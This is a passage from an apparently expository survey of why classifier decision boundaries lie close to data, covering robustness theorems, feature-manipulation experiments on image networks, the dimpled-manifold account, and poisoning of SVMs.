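Their example uses images with a single vertical or horizontal line. In a 2 × 2 image, let x₁ and x₂ be the left column from top to bottom, and x₃ and x₄ the right column. Pixels on the line have the value 1 and the others 0. All pixels of a vertical-line image are then brightened by 0.05, and all pixels of a horizontal-line image are darkened by 0.05. A linear classifier can separate the classes only through this slight difference in brightness, which limits its average boundary distance to 0.1. The quadratic score

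(x₁ − x₄)(x₂ − x₃)

is 1 for vertical lines and −1 for horizontal ones, whatever the brightness. Reaching its boundary means making two opposite corners equal, which takes a change of 0.71.

Fawzi and colleagues then trained SVMs on two real tasks, telling the digit 4 from the digit 5 and telling aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10. They scaled every image to length 1. They estimated the distances in the table with an attack and averaged them over training images.

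| Classifier | Digits: test error | Digits: distance | CIFAR-10: test error | CIFAR-10: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 7.0% | 0.08 | 21.3% | 0.04 |
| Polynomial, degree 2 | 1.0% | 0.19 | 15.3% | 0.03 |
| Polynomial, degree 3 | 0.6% | 0.24 | 15.0% | 0.04 |
| Gaussian kernel, σ² = 0.1 | 0.5% | 0.32 | 13.1% | 0.06 |

Greater flexibility helped on the digits, where the Gaussian kernel's distance was four times the linear classifier's, but it made little difference on the photographs. The explanation also fits large networks poorly. Two networks with 16 and 19 layers are far more flexible than any of these SVMs, but Fawzi and colleagues found that perturbations only 0.3% as long as the image changed their labels. A flexible family may contain a robust classifier that training does not find, and Fawzi and colleagues suggest that better training methods may be necessary.

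### Concentration of measure

Other theorems make assumptions about the data but none about the classifier. Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Spheres*, consider inputs spread evenly over two concentric spheres, one for each class. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) gives the radii as 1.0 and 1.3. A classifier that thresholds the input's length at 1.15 labels every input correctly, and its boundary is 0.15 from each of them.

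For a given error rate, the theorem puts an upper limit on the average distance from a point on the inner sphere to the nearest misclassified point on that sphere. The proof uses an isoperimetric inequality, a result about which shapes have the least surface for their size, to show that this distance is greatest when the errors form a single round cap, cut from the sphere by a plane. In high dimension, even a small cap is close to most of the sphere. Each coordinate of a random point on the unit sphere in d dimensions has a standard deviation of 1/√d, so almost all points lie near the equator, whichever direction one chooses as the pole. For d = 500, a cap containing 1% of the points begins only 2.33/√500 ≈ 0.10 above the equator. If a classifier gets 1% of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance to the nearest error is therefore at most about 0.10.

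The result weakens as accuracy improves. At an error rate of one in a million, the limit is 0.21, which is larger than the best boundary's distance from the data. For a perfect classifier, the theorem gives no limit.

*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi and colleagues, 2018) applies a similar argument to one class at a time on a unit sphere. Suppose the classifier gives that class's label to at most half of the sphere. The argument has three steps:

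1. The inputs with any other label cover at least half of the sphere. By the isoperimetric inequality, widening this region by ε covers at least as much as widening a half-sphere by ε.
2. The share of the sphere left uncovered is at most about exp(−dε²/2). For d = 3,072 and ε = 0.1, this is about two in ten million.
3. If the class's probability density is nowhere more than V times the density of an even spread, at most V times that share of its members escape. All others are either misclassified or within ε of an input with another label.

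With V = 1,000, only about 0.02% of the class escapes, whatever the shape of the boundary. But the result depends heavily on V, which may be enormous for images. Pixel values are never negative, so images scaled to length 1 all lie in a part of the sphere that makes up 2⁻ᵈ of its surface, and V is at least 2ᵈ. The argument then gives no guarantee until ε exceeds about 1.18, however large d is, and no two such images are more than 1.57 apart along the sphere.

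Subtracting the average image would remove this restriction. A harder problem is that photographs fill only a tiny fraction of the available space, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar values. If photographs lie exactly on a lower-dimensional surface, no finite V exists. The theorem then does not apply to them, and they may be close to the boundary or far from it.

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) applies the inequality to added noise, so it needs no assumptions about images. Among all sets with a given probability under a normal distribution, half-spaces gain the least probability when extended by a given distance. Suppose a classifier mislabels a share μ < ½ of the noisy copies of an image, where the noise is normal with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. At least half of the copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. For σ =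 0.1 and μ = 1%, this distance is 0.23, while the noise itself has a length of about 5.5 in 3,072 dimensions. The formula resembles the one for randomised smoothing, where a half-space was also the extreme case. It guarantees errors close to at least half of the noisy copies, but not necessarily close to the original image.

### The cost of keeping a boundary

A boundary also has a cost when attackers can move inputs, because even correctly classified inputs near it are at risk. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, separate this cost from ordinary mistakes. Their theorem relates three quantities:

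- The ordinary excess risk E₀ is the classifier's error rate minus that of the Bayes classifier.
- The boundary probability B is the chance that a random input has two different predicted labels within distance r.
- The adversarial excess risk Eᵣ is the error rate when an attacker can move every input by up to r, minus the Bayes classifier's error rate without an attack.

For every classifier and data distribution,

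½(E₀ + B) ≤ Eᵣ ≤ E₀ + B

The proof is done separately for each input. If all inputs within r of it have the same predicted label, the attacker cannot change the prediction, and the adversarial excess equals the ordinary excess. If both labels occur within r, the attacker can always cause an error. The Bayes classifier's error at that input is between 0 and ½, so the adversarial excess is between ½ and 1. Averaging over all inputs gives the two bounds.

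In the balanced example with normal classes at −1 and +1 and the boundary at 0, the ordinary excess is 0. For r = 0.5, the boundary probability is 24.2%. The theorem puts the adversarial excess between 12.1% and 24.2%, and the exact value is 15.0%.

Zhang and colleagues also prove a lower bound that holds for every classifier. It applies where the more probable label switches within a short stretch of input space. A classifier can either "erase" the switch by giving the whole stretch one label, which adds ordinary errors, or "retain" it, which puts a boundary there and exposes inputs within r of that boundary to perturbations.

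The loss from erasing depends on how quickly the probability of a positive label can change. Suppose that moving a distance h changes this probability by at most a constant times hᵝ, where the smoothness β is at most 1. On a stretch of width h, the probability can then rise to about hᵝ above ½ on one side and fall equally far below ½ on the other. Ignoring constants, erasing adds a loss of h × hᵝ = hᵝ⁺¹, and retaining the switch adds a loss of r. For β = 1 and r = 0.01, erasing a stretch of width 0.05 adds a loss of 0.0025, which is smaller than the loss from retaining the switch. For a width of 0.2, erasing adds a loss of 0.04, so retaining the switch gives the smaller loss.

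The least favourable distributions have stretches for which both options cost the same, so h = r^(1/(β+1)). A further assumption limits how many such stretches there can be: the chance that the label probability is within t of ½ is at most a constant times tᵅ. This allows about h^(αβ−1) stretches when αβ is below 1, for a total cost of about

r^(β(1+α)/(β+1))

For β = 1, α = ½ and r = 0.0001, there can be ten stretches of width 0.01, which together contribute 0.001, ten times as much as a single boundary would. When αβ is above 1, the total is proportional to r. When αβ = 1, the total can include an additional logarithmic factor.

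Smoothness can differ between coordinates, and the lowest value determines how much error an attack adds. This is because an attacker can put the whole perturbation into one coordinate, and the label can change most sharply along the least smooth one. With α = 1 and smoothness 1 in both of two coordinates, the added error is of order r. Lowering one coordinate's smoothness to ½ raises the order to r^(2/3), which is 0.01 instead of 0.001 when r = 0.001. Making the other coordinate smoother does not change this order, but it helps in estimating the classifier from a sample, because the estimation error depends on the harmonic mean of the smoothness values.

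More data reduces the estimation error but not the error added by the attack, which remains in the worst case even if the distribution is known. The two terms together give the minimax rate, the best worst-case performance any method can achieve. Zhang and colleagues construct a classifier that attains this rate up to constants.

Their theorem assumes that inputs occur throughout a cube, with a density that is nowhere close to 0. This may be reasonable when each input consists of a few measurements, but photographs leave almost all of pixel space empty, so the rates do not apply to them. On 569 breast-tumour cases with three features, the new classifier averaged 6.4% error over attacks of different sizes, compared with 8.9% for k-NN with adversarial pruning and 6.8% for an adversarially trained network.

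### Whether accuracy and robustness conflict

The most accurate boundary can differ from the most robust one. If 90% of cases in the running example are negative, the boundary with the lowest ordinary error is at 1.10. If an attacker can move every case by 0.5, the boundary with the lowest error under attack is at 2.20, because the attack has the same effect as moving each class mean 0.5 toward the other.

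| Boundary | Ordinary error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 7.0% | 12.2% |
| 2.20 | 8.9% | 9.9% |

With equally common classes, a boundary at 0 is best for both.

Zhang and colleagues show that a conflict can also arise when learning from a sample. In one of their examples, a method with the best possible rate for ordinary error has a worst-case adversarial excess larger by a factor of order n^(1/24), where n is the sample size. This factor grows without limit, but it is only about 1.8 for a million examples.

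Tsipras and colleagues proved in 2019 that, for a particular distribution, any classifier with high ordinary accuracy has low robust accuracy. In one example of such a distribution, a strong coordinate equals the label (+1 or −1) in 95% of cases and its opposite in the rest. There are also 10,000 weak coordinates, each with a mean of 0.03 times the label and independent normal noise of standard deviation 1. The sign of the weak coordinates' sum matches the label in 99.87% of cases. An attacker who moves each weak coordinate by 0.06 against the label gives them the same distribution as in the other class, and the sum's accuracy falls to 0.13%. The strong coordinate alone gives 95% accuracy with or without this attack.

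This conflict affects every classifier, because after the attack a positive case with a correct strong coordinate looks exactly like an ordinary negative case with a wrong one. If a classifier gets some share of the attacked cases right, it gets the same share of those ordinary cases wrong. The attacked cases are 19 times as common, since 95/5 = 19, so robust accuracy is at most 19 times the ordinary error rate. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy therefore has a robust accuracy of at most 19%.

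Yang and colleagues, who also proposed adversarial pruning, replied in a separate 2020 paper that common image sets are different. In these sets, images of different classes are further apart than the perturbations researchers usually test. If every positive input is at least 2r from every negative one, a classifier can use this score:

distance to the nearest negative input − distance to the nearest positive input

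The score is at least 2r in absolute value at every input of either class. As with 1-NN, the label cannot change until the input has moved by half the score's absolute value, which is at least r. So in any norm, there is a classifier with perfect accuracy whose boundary is at least r from every such input.

In the 2015 experiments by Fawzi and colleagues, the average l2 distance from a training image to the nearest one of the other class was 0.72 for the digits and 0.39 for the photographs of aeroplanes and cars. A 1-NN classifier would therefore have average boundary distances of at least half those distances, 0.36 and 0.195. The best SVM averaged 0.32 on the digits but only 0.06 on the photographs. A few pairs of images from different classes may be much closer than average, and whether a robust classifier exists at a given r depends on the closest pair.

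A large minimum distance between classes in a sample does not prove that the classes themselves are separated. In the example with 10,000 weak coordinates, two randomly drawn cases from opposite classes nearly always differ by more than 5 in at least one coordinate, which is over 80 times the size of the attack. The distance-based score would classify any ordinary-sized sample from this distribution perfectly and robustly, but no classifier can have both high accuracy and high robust accuracy on new cases. Applying the measured separation to new photographs therefore requires assuming that they are also far from the other classes.

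Even if the classes are separated, a training method still has to find the robust classifier from limited data. The distance-based score uses every possible input of each class, and replacing these with the training images turns it into 1-NN, which is often inaccurate on photographs. Results on the concentric spheres depend heavily on the method. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) gives a method that learns a nearly perfect robust classifier for the spheres from a modest amount of data. It also cites the finding by Gilmer and colleagues that robust training of standard networks on this task becomes extremely difficult in high dimension, although a single threshold on the input's length solves it.

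## Experiments that change the features in the training data

The theorems limit how far a boundary can be from the data, but they don't explain why a network's boundary is close to its inputs in some directions and far in others. One way to look for the cause is to change one property of the training data, train the same kind of network again and compare the boundary distances. In these experiments, a feature is any property of the input that a classifier could compute, and it is informative if it helps predict the class.

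### One informative direction among a hundred

Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, built a data set with only one informative direction. Each of its 10,000 training points has 100 coordinates. The first depends only on the label, and the other 99 are normal noise with standard deviation 1. They then applied one random rotation to the whole set, which spread the informative direction across the inputs. They trained a network with ten hidden layers of 500 neurons, which classified the test points perfectly. For 1,000 points, they estimated the distance to the boundary with a version of the DeepFool attack restricted to chosen directions. They also tested logistic regression, a linear classifier.

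| Permitted directions | Network: median distance | Network: 5th to 95th percentile | Logistic regression: median |
|---|---|---|---|
| The informative direction | 2.50 | 1.74 to 3.22 | 2.49 |
| All 99 directions orthogonal to it | 12.36 | 4.85 to 31.60 | 38.3 |
| A random three-dimensional part of those 99 | 102.0 | 30.68 to 229.5 | 193.0 |
| A random three-dimensional part of all 100 | 27.90 | 17.21 to 80.61 | 12.08 |

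The paper defines the first coordinate as ε times the label, with ε = 5. This would put the classes at −5 and +5, so a boundary midway between them would be 5 from each, not the reported 2.50. An off-centre boundary cannot explain the difference, because a flat boundary closer to one class is further from the other, and the two classes' distances would still average about 5. But for logistic regression, 90% of the distances are between 2.39 and 2.60. The classes were therefore probably at −2.5 and +2.5, with ε as the full gap between them, which also fits the paper's statement that the median distance is ε/2.

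The square-root rule for random subspaces accounts for most of the gap between 12.36 and 102.0. It predicts a ratio of √(99/3) ≈ 5.7, and the measured ratio is 8.3. The last row shows why the choice of directions matters, since three random directions out of all 100 usually overlap slightly with the informative one, which reduces the contrast.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues conclude that the network is approximately insensitive to the noise directions. This is generous, since the boundary is 12.36 away in those directions, which is only five times its distance of 2.50 in the informative direction and not much more than the length of a typical noise vector, about 10. Some sensitivity is unavoidable because noise never averages out exactly in a finite sample. They calculate this effect for a linear classifier after one step of gradient descent. With the classes at ±2.5, the informative coordinate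 gets a weight of 25,000 and each noise coordinate a random weight of about 100. The 99 noise weights have a combined length of about 1,000, which puts the boundary about 63 away in the noise directions. The network's boundary is only about a fifth as far away as this, and a third as far away as logistic regression's, so the finite sample explains only part of the network's sensitivity.

### Swapping and removing image frequencies

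Nobody knows the full list of informative features in photographs, so Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues grouped directions by spatial frequency, using the discrete cosine transform, which writes an image as a weighted sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies describe gradual changes across the image, and high frequencies describe fine detail. In networks trained on MNIST and on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the boundary was close in low-frequency directions and far in high-frequency ones. On CIFAR-10, the distances were fairly even across frequencies.

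This pattern could come from the network design rather than the data. To test this, the researchers swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained new networks. On MNIST and ImageNet, the pattern of distances largely swapped too, though not exactly. On CIFAR-10, the distances had differed little between frequencies before the swap. Test accuracy stayed at 99.3% on MNIST but fell from 76.2% to 68.1% on ImageNet, where the researchers also cut training short to save computation. The network design therefore cannot be the only cause of the pattern, but it may still affect how well a network uses the swapped features.

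In one experiment, researchers removed the high frequencies from CIFAR-10 images, keeping a 16 × 16 block of the 32 × 32 frequency coefficients. A network trained on these filtered images had a decision boundary far from the images in the high-frequency directions, but still classified 89.7% of the original test images correctly, compared with 93.0% for the same design trained on the originals. The network trained on the originals classified only 27.5% of the filtered test images correctly, because removing the high frequencies moved many images across nearby boundaries in those directions. Two other network designs scored 47.0% and 61.4% on the same filtered test.

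A boundary in these directions can also disappear and return during training. In another experiment, a network trained on a mixture of images containing only low or only high frequencies reached 57.3% accuracy on the high-frequency images. After 30 more passes through the low-frequency images alone, this accuracy fell to 10.0%, the level of guessing, and the boundary in the high-frequency directions moved far away. Another 30 passes through the full mixture restored the accuracy to 59.1% and brought most of the boundary back.

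### Small displacements that remove a boundary elsewhere

Another constructed data set has two informative directions. In the first, positive points are at +ε and negative points at −ε, with ε small. (If the printed definition contains the same slip as before, the true positions are ±ε/2.) In the second, the classes alternate, with positive points at −60, −40, …, 40 and negative points at −50, −30, …, 50. The other 98 coordinates are noise. A network can separate the classes with one flat boundary across the first direction or with eleven changes of label along the second. The flat boundary would be ε from the points, whereas the alternating boundary could be 5 from the nearest points.

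When ε was below 0.2, the networks used the alternating pattern and were almost insensitive to the first direction. At about 0.5, they abruptly switched to using only the first direction and became insensitive to the second. Moving each training point by about 0.3 thus removed a boundary about 5 units away in an orthogonal direction. All the networks had perfect test accuracy, and different random seeds gave the same result.

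The flat boundary was about ten times closer to the points than the alternating one, so training did not produce the boundary farthest from the points. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues conjecture that training tends to produce boundaries that leave straight paths between points of the same class. They acknowledge that other tendencies of training could cause the same switch.

### How adversarial training moves the boundary

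Adversarial training also moves the training points slightly, but it chooses the displacements anew as the network changes. It tries to solve this problem:

minimise over θ the average of max loss(θ; x + δ, y), where the maximum is over all δ with |δ| ≤ ε

Here θ stands for the network's parameters and the average is over the training examples (x, y). The usual procedure is a loop:

1. Take a batch of training images and their labels.
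2. Calculate how the loss changes with each pixel, and move every image a fixed distance in the direction that raises its loss fastest.
3. If the total perturbation is longer than ε, shorten it to ε. Clip any pixel value outside the permitted range.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times.
5. Adjust the parameters to lower the loss on the perturbed images, using their original labels.
6. Go to the next batch and compute new perturbations for the updated network.

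Steps 2 to 4 are an attack called projected gradient descent (PGD), which only approximates the true maximum. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) used seven gradient steps of length 0.1 and a limit of 0.5 on CIFAR-10.

A perturbation that doesn't reach the boundary can still move it by making a feature less reliable. Suppose two equally common classes have means (1, 0.1) and (−1, −0.1). The coordinates are independent and normal, with standard deviations of 1 for x₁ and 0.1 for x₂. The most accurate boundary is x₁ + 10x₂ = 0, which is 0.2 from the positive mean along x₂. If an attacker can move every point by an l2 distance of 0.1, the best linear boundary becomes x₁ + 1.6x₂ = 0, which is 0.72 from the positive mean along x₂, although no point moved by more than 0.1. Shifting each class by 0.1 can cancel the difference between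 their means in x₂, so a robust classifier gives x₂ much less weight. Accuracy under attack rises from 75.9% to 83.1%, while ordinary accuracy falls from 92.1% to 87.4%.

In image networks, adversarial training also moves the boundary in directions that the perturbations hardly use. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 produced perturbations with almost no high-frequency content, yet the distance to the boundary grew most in high-frequency directions. On ImageNet, the distance in those directions was already much larger than the training perturbations, and adversarial training increased it further. They attribute this to the mechanism in the two-direction experiment, where small displacements hide some features and the network then learns a different boundary. The analogy is plausible, but the measurements on images do not identify which features disappeared.

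Modifying even a few training images can move the boundary near them. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues replaced 100 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images with adversarial versions, kept the correct labels, and briefly continued training. The boundary moved much further from those images in the direction of the original attack, but changed much less around 1,000 unmodified images. Test accuracy stayed at 90%.

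A larger perturbation limit can also remove useful features. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) examines features shared by several classes, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. It reports that networks are more likely to drop these features when the limit is large, and that dropping them late in training makes the networks more vulnerable to attack.

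### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues propose that boundaries are close to images because many informative features are easy to reverse. They treat a feature as a function f(x), scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels y of +1 and −1, f is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robust if this average stays positive when an attacker applies the worst permitted perturbation to each input. A non-robust feature is useful but not robust. In the example above, x₂ is non-robust against shifts larger than 0.1.

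To test the idea, they built a "robust" version of CIFAR-10. They trained a network adversarially. Then, for each training image, they adjusted the pixels of another, randomly chosen image until the network's last hidden layer responded to it almost as it did to the original. They gave the new image the original's label. They built a non-robust version the same way, but with an ordinarily trained network. They then trained new networks on each version by ordinary methods and tested them on unmodified CIFAR-10 images.

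| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy, l2 limit 0.25 | Robust accuracy, l2 limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, robust version | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, non-robust version | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training therefore does not always produce a boundary close to the data. But the robust version of the training data contains information from an adversarially trained network, and some of that network's robustness did not transfer. Ilyas and colleagues also had to assume that adjusting the pixels did not introduce other useful features.

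The best-known experiment by Ilyas and colleagues used images with apparently wrong labels. They changed each training image by at most 0.5 in l2 norm so that an ordinary network assigned it a different class, then made that class its label. For example, a picture of a cat with a barely visible perturbation might be labelled "dog". The new class was chosen at random in one version of the experiment, while in the other every image of one class received the label of the next. They then trained new networks on only these images and tested them on clean images with correct labels.

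| Training labels | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, labels shifted by one class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

(Restricted ImageNet groups part of ImageNet into nine classes.)

The shifted labels are stronger evidence, because a network that relied on visible shapes would call every clean cat a "dog". The trained network gave 43.7% of CIFAR-10 test images the correct label, compared with 10% for guessing, and only 16.2% the shifted label. It must have learned patterns in the perturbations that also occur in clean images of the target class. When Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to create the perturbations, the result reversed, with 5.8% of test images given the correct label and 65.5% the shifted one.

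### Whether the perturbations carry class information

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, one of several published replies, Goh (2019) asked whether the perturbations might also contain faint traces of robust features. He trained a linear classifier on ten provably robust features. It reached 23.5% accuracy when the new labels were random, so part of the 63.3% with random labels may come from robust features. (Goh compares his 23.5% with a total of 88%, but the 88% appears to be the Restricted ImageNet result.) When the new labels were shifted by the fixed rule, the classifier reached only 6.8%, which is below chance, and Goh found no such leakage.

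Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that adversarial perturbations need not contain any useful features. His attack pushes an image towards the target class on one network while keeping ten other networks confident of the true class. These perturbations rarely worked on newly trained networks. He then repeated the experiment with shifted labels on CIFAR-10:

| Perturbation | Success on a new network | Correct labels after training | Shifted labels after training |
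|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attack, l2 | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, l2 | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |
| Ordinary attack, l-infinity | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack, l-infinity | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

With his perturbations, the networks learned almost nothing about the correct labels and relied mostly on the images' visible features. Even with the ordinary l-infinity attack, these features had more influence than the perturbations, so the preference that Ilyas and colleagues found does not hold for every attack.

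Nakkiran also objects to how Ilyas and colleagues define a non-robust feature. For any robust feature, there is another function that matches it on all real data but changes abruptly very close to those data. This function counts as a non-robust feature, so every data set with a robust feature also has non-robust ones. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is broader than the intuitive idea, but argue that artificial features of this kind would not have let their networks classify clean images.

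Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, obtained a similar result without perturbing any images. He trained a network briefly, to 63.1% test accuracy, and kept only the 18,768 training images it got wrong, labelled with those wrong predictions. A new network trained on these images classified 49.7% of the test set correctly. He also labelled clothing images with a digit classifier's predictions, and a network trained on them recognised 91.0% of MNIST digits. Wallace concludes that the labels transfer information from the first network to the second, a process called distillation, and that the experiment with perturbed images is a special case of this process.

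In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team replied that such a transfer supports their view, since a network can pass on only what it has learned about the classes. They added that the labels of Nakkiran's images also match the first network's predictions, but the second network did not recover the first one's boundary, so consistent labels alone are not enough to transfer the boundary. They accepted that some adversarial examples are bugs, but claimed that useful non-robust features exist, so removing the bugs would not remove all adversarial examples.

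*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps both categories. It uses the term "adversarial bugs" for perturbations that exploit blind spots in one network's weights without adding or removing features of the data.

### The dimpled-manifold account

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) proposes a geometric explanation of adversarial examples. Like Tanay and Griffin's boundary-tilting account, it assumes that images lie near a thin surface, or manifold, in pixel space, but it allows the boundary to curve. In this model, the boundary moves close to the surface early in training, almost parallel to it, and later develops shallow dimples that put each training image on the correct side. The shortest path across the boundary then leads away from the surface, roughly at a right angle, so the perturbation looks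 like noise.

The dimples offer another explanation for the experiment with wrong labels. Suppose a cat image is at height 0 and the boundary is at −1, with "dog" below it. The attack moves the image to −2 and labels it "dog". A new network trained on such images then has a boundary slightly above them, again at about −1. The clean cat at height 0 is on the "cat" side, although the new network was never trained on a correctly labelled cat. The same argument applies in reverse to dogs. This explanation does not require a list of robust and non-robust features, though Shamir and colleagues regard it as compatible with the account based on those features and associate non-robust features with directions that lead off the surface.

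Both phases were directly visible in small networks trained on points along a line or in a plane. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell during the first few passes through the data and then fluctuated. A second network, trained to compress and reconstruct images, approximated the image surface. The part of an adversarial perturbation that led off this surface was almost enough to change the label by itself, whereas the part along the surface had little effect. Attacks confined to the surface needed much larger perturbations, which visibly altered the object.

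A random perturbation would also be nearly at right angles to the surface. If the surface has a hundredth as many dimensions as pixel space, the square-root rule puts only about a tenth of the perturbation's length along it. The fact that attacks confined to the surface have to be longer is therefore better evidence than the right angle alone. Nakkiran's result is harder to explain. His perturbations also cross the first network's boundary, and his labels match the new side, yet the second network does not reproduce that boundary. A picture with a single "up" direction does not explain why only some crossings can be learned. Shamir and colleagues also leave open why perturbations often work on several networks.

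The accounts differ most clearly on adversarial training. Shamir and colleagues argue that it mainly deepens the dimples and leaves the rest of the boundary much as it was. Ilyas and colleagues argue that it makes the network use different features. The CIFAR-10 measurements by Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues fit the second view better, because the boundary moved furthest in directions that the perturbations hardly used, whereas deeper dimples would be expected mainly along the perturbations. These measurements do not test the two views directly, because the frequency directions do not separate movement along the image surface from movement off it.

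### What these designs establish about cause

Removing high frequencies from CIFAR-10 changed only the training images, so the result supports the causal claim that informative features in those directions had kept the boundary close. However, the presence of informative features does not guarantee a close boundary. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues removed the low frequencies from MNIST, a network reached 98.7% accuracy on the remaining high-frequency detail. Networks trained on ordinary MNIST images mostly ignore this detail and have a distant boundary in those directions. The boundary's position therefore depends on which of the available features a network learns to use, as well as on the data.

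The experiments can attribute a boundary's movement to a frequency block but not to a single feature, because each block contains many features. The distances are upper bounds computed with DeepFool, so some of the large ones may be overestimates. The informative directions are known exactly in the constructed 100-dimensional data, but real images do not have just one or two informative directions among independent noise.

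The relabelled data sets show that small perturbations can carry enough class information to train a classifier. They do not show how much an ordinary network's accuracy, or the closeness of its boundary to the images, depends on such information. The perturbations come from a trained network, which may concentrate patterns that are weaker in natural images. The main results come from small photographs in ten classes and larger ones in nine broad groups. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the approach to medical images, where a feature that people cannot see might reflect a real difference in tissue or only a difference between scanners.

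## Experiments that corrupt, relabel or redraw the training data

A boundary can also move when the features stay the same and only a few training examples or labels change, or when the same network is retrained on a new sample. How far it moves depends on how much the score changes and how steep the score is at the boundary.

### How far a change in the score moves the boundary

Let f be a two-class score before a change in training and f + g the score afterwards, so g is the change in the score at each input. Start at a point x₀ on the old boundary, where f(x₀) = 0, and move a distance t along the boundary's normal, the direction in which f rises fastest. For small t, f is now about t|∇f(x₀)|, where |∇f(x₀)| is the length of the score's gradient with respect to the input. The new boundary lies where t|∇f(x₀)| + g(x₀) = 0, which gives

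boundary shift = −g(x₀) / |∇f(x₀)|

The minus sign means that a rise in the score moves the boundary toward the negative side, which enlarges the positive region.

In the example with normal classes at −1 and +1, raising the share of negatives to 90% lowers the score 2x by ln 9 ≈ 2.20 everywhere. The score has a slope of 2, so the boundary moves by 2.20/2 = 1.10. If the slope were 0.1, the boundary would move by 22. Even a small change in the score moves the boundary a long way where the score is nearly flat.

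The formula is exact in this example because the slope stays the same. Training usually changes the slope too, which makes the formula only a first-order approximation. Moving the SVM's training point A from (2, 0) to (1.4, 0) raises the score on the old boundary by 0.43. The formula predicts a shift of 0.38, but the true shift is 0.27. If A moves by only 0.02, the prediction is within about 1% of the true shift.

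### Changed labels and average error

An input's label changes if g(x) has the opposite sign to f(x) and is larger in absolute value. The average error can stay almost the same even if many labels change, because some of the new labels are right. In the balanced example, moving the boundary from 0 to 0.1 relabels 2.4% of cases but raises the error only from 15.87% to 15.99%, because just over half of the relabelled cases were correct before. Near the best boundary, the number of relabelled cases grows in proportion to the shift, while the added error grows with the square of the shift.

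Geiger, Jacot and colleagues (2019) argue in *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning* that the same square law holds for neural networks, and they tested both the law and the shift formula. They trained networks of many sizes to tell odd from even MNIST digits, using ten numbers to summarise each image. The runs differed only in their random starting parameters. They then compared the boundary of a single network with that of the average score over many runs.

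For 200 test images between the two boundaries, the single network's score was followed along its gradient to see whether it reached 0 where the linear estimate predicted. The estimate was usually good even for a network with 938 parameters, and it improved for networks with 13,623 and 6.4 million. Across network sizes, the typical shift grew as the estimate to the power 1.1, where exact proportionality would give 1. The added error grew as the shift to the power 2.5, so the square law, which would give 2, fits less well. These shifts came from random starting parameters, not altered data, but the formula's derivation does not depend on why the score changed.

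### Poisoning

*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) studies how much damage an attacker can do by adding one mislabelled point to the training set. An SVM's solution changes smoothly as a training point moves, as long as the set of support vectors stays the same. The attacker can therefore predict how moving the added point will shift the boundary, and search for the position that does the most damage.

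They tested this on three pairs of MNIST digits (7 and 1, 9 and 8, 4 and 0) with linear SVMs trained on only 100 images. In their example runs, the test error was 2–5% after they added a copied image with its label flipped, and rose to 15–20% when they altered that image's content. The altered images looked like blends of the two digits. In one case, the lower part of a 7 had straightened to resemble a 1.

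A mislabeled point's position affects how much it can damage a linear SVM, because the SVM's weights are a sum of training points, each multiplied by at most the penalty constant C. A single wrong label therefore has limited influence unless the point is far from the other data. In a two-dimensional test, Biggio and colleagues had to confine the added point to a square, and the most damaging position they found was at a corner. With a Gaussian kernel, a distant point has almost no similarity to ordinary inputs, so moving it further away eventually makes it harmless.

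The experiment is a worst case, since the attacker knows the whole training set and the set is very small. When Biggio and colleagues repeated it with more added points and new random samples, the error grew steadily with the share of added points but varied a lot between runs.

Deep networks seem harder to damage in this way. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (Paleka and Sanyal, 2022) notes that attacks that flip a small share of labels have had surprisingly little effect on networks' test error. It cites a finding by Lu and colleagues that, on some data sets, deliberate poisoning lowers test accuracy about as much as random label noise does.

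Test accuracy can miss attacks on particular inputs. A backdoor attack trains a network to misclassify inputs that contain a hidden pattern, but the network can still classify ordinary test images as accurately as a network without the backdoor. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) cites evidence that a small fraction of poisoned data can cause severe failures.

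*On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) measures the risk to one input by the smallest number of training labels that someone would have to change before a classifier of the given type could assign that input a chosen label. In one example, changing two training labels to "4" was enough to get a test digit classified as "4". This measure is similar to boundary distance, except that it counts changed training labels. A successful attack gives only an upper bound on either quantity.

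### Certificates against changed examples

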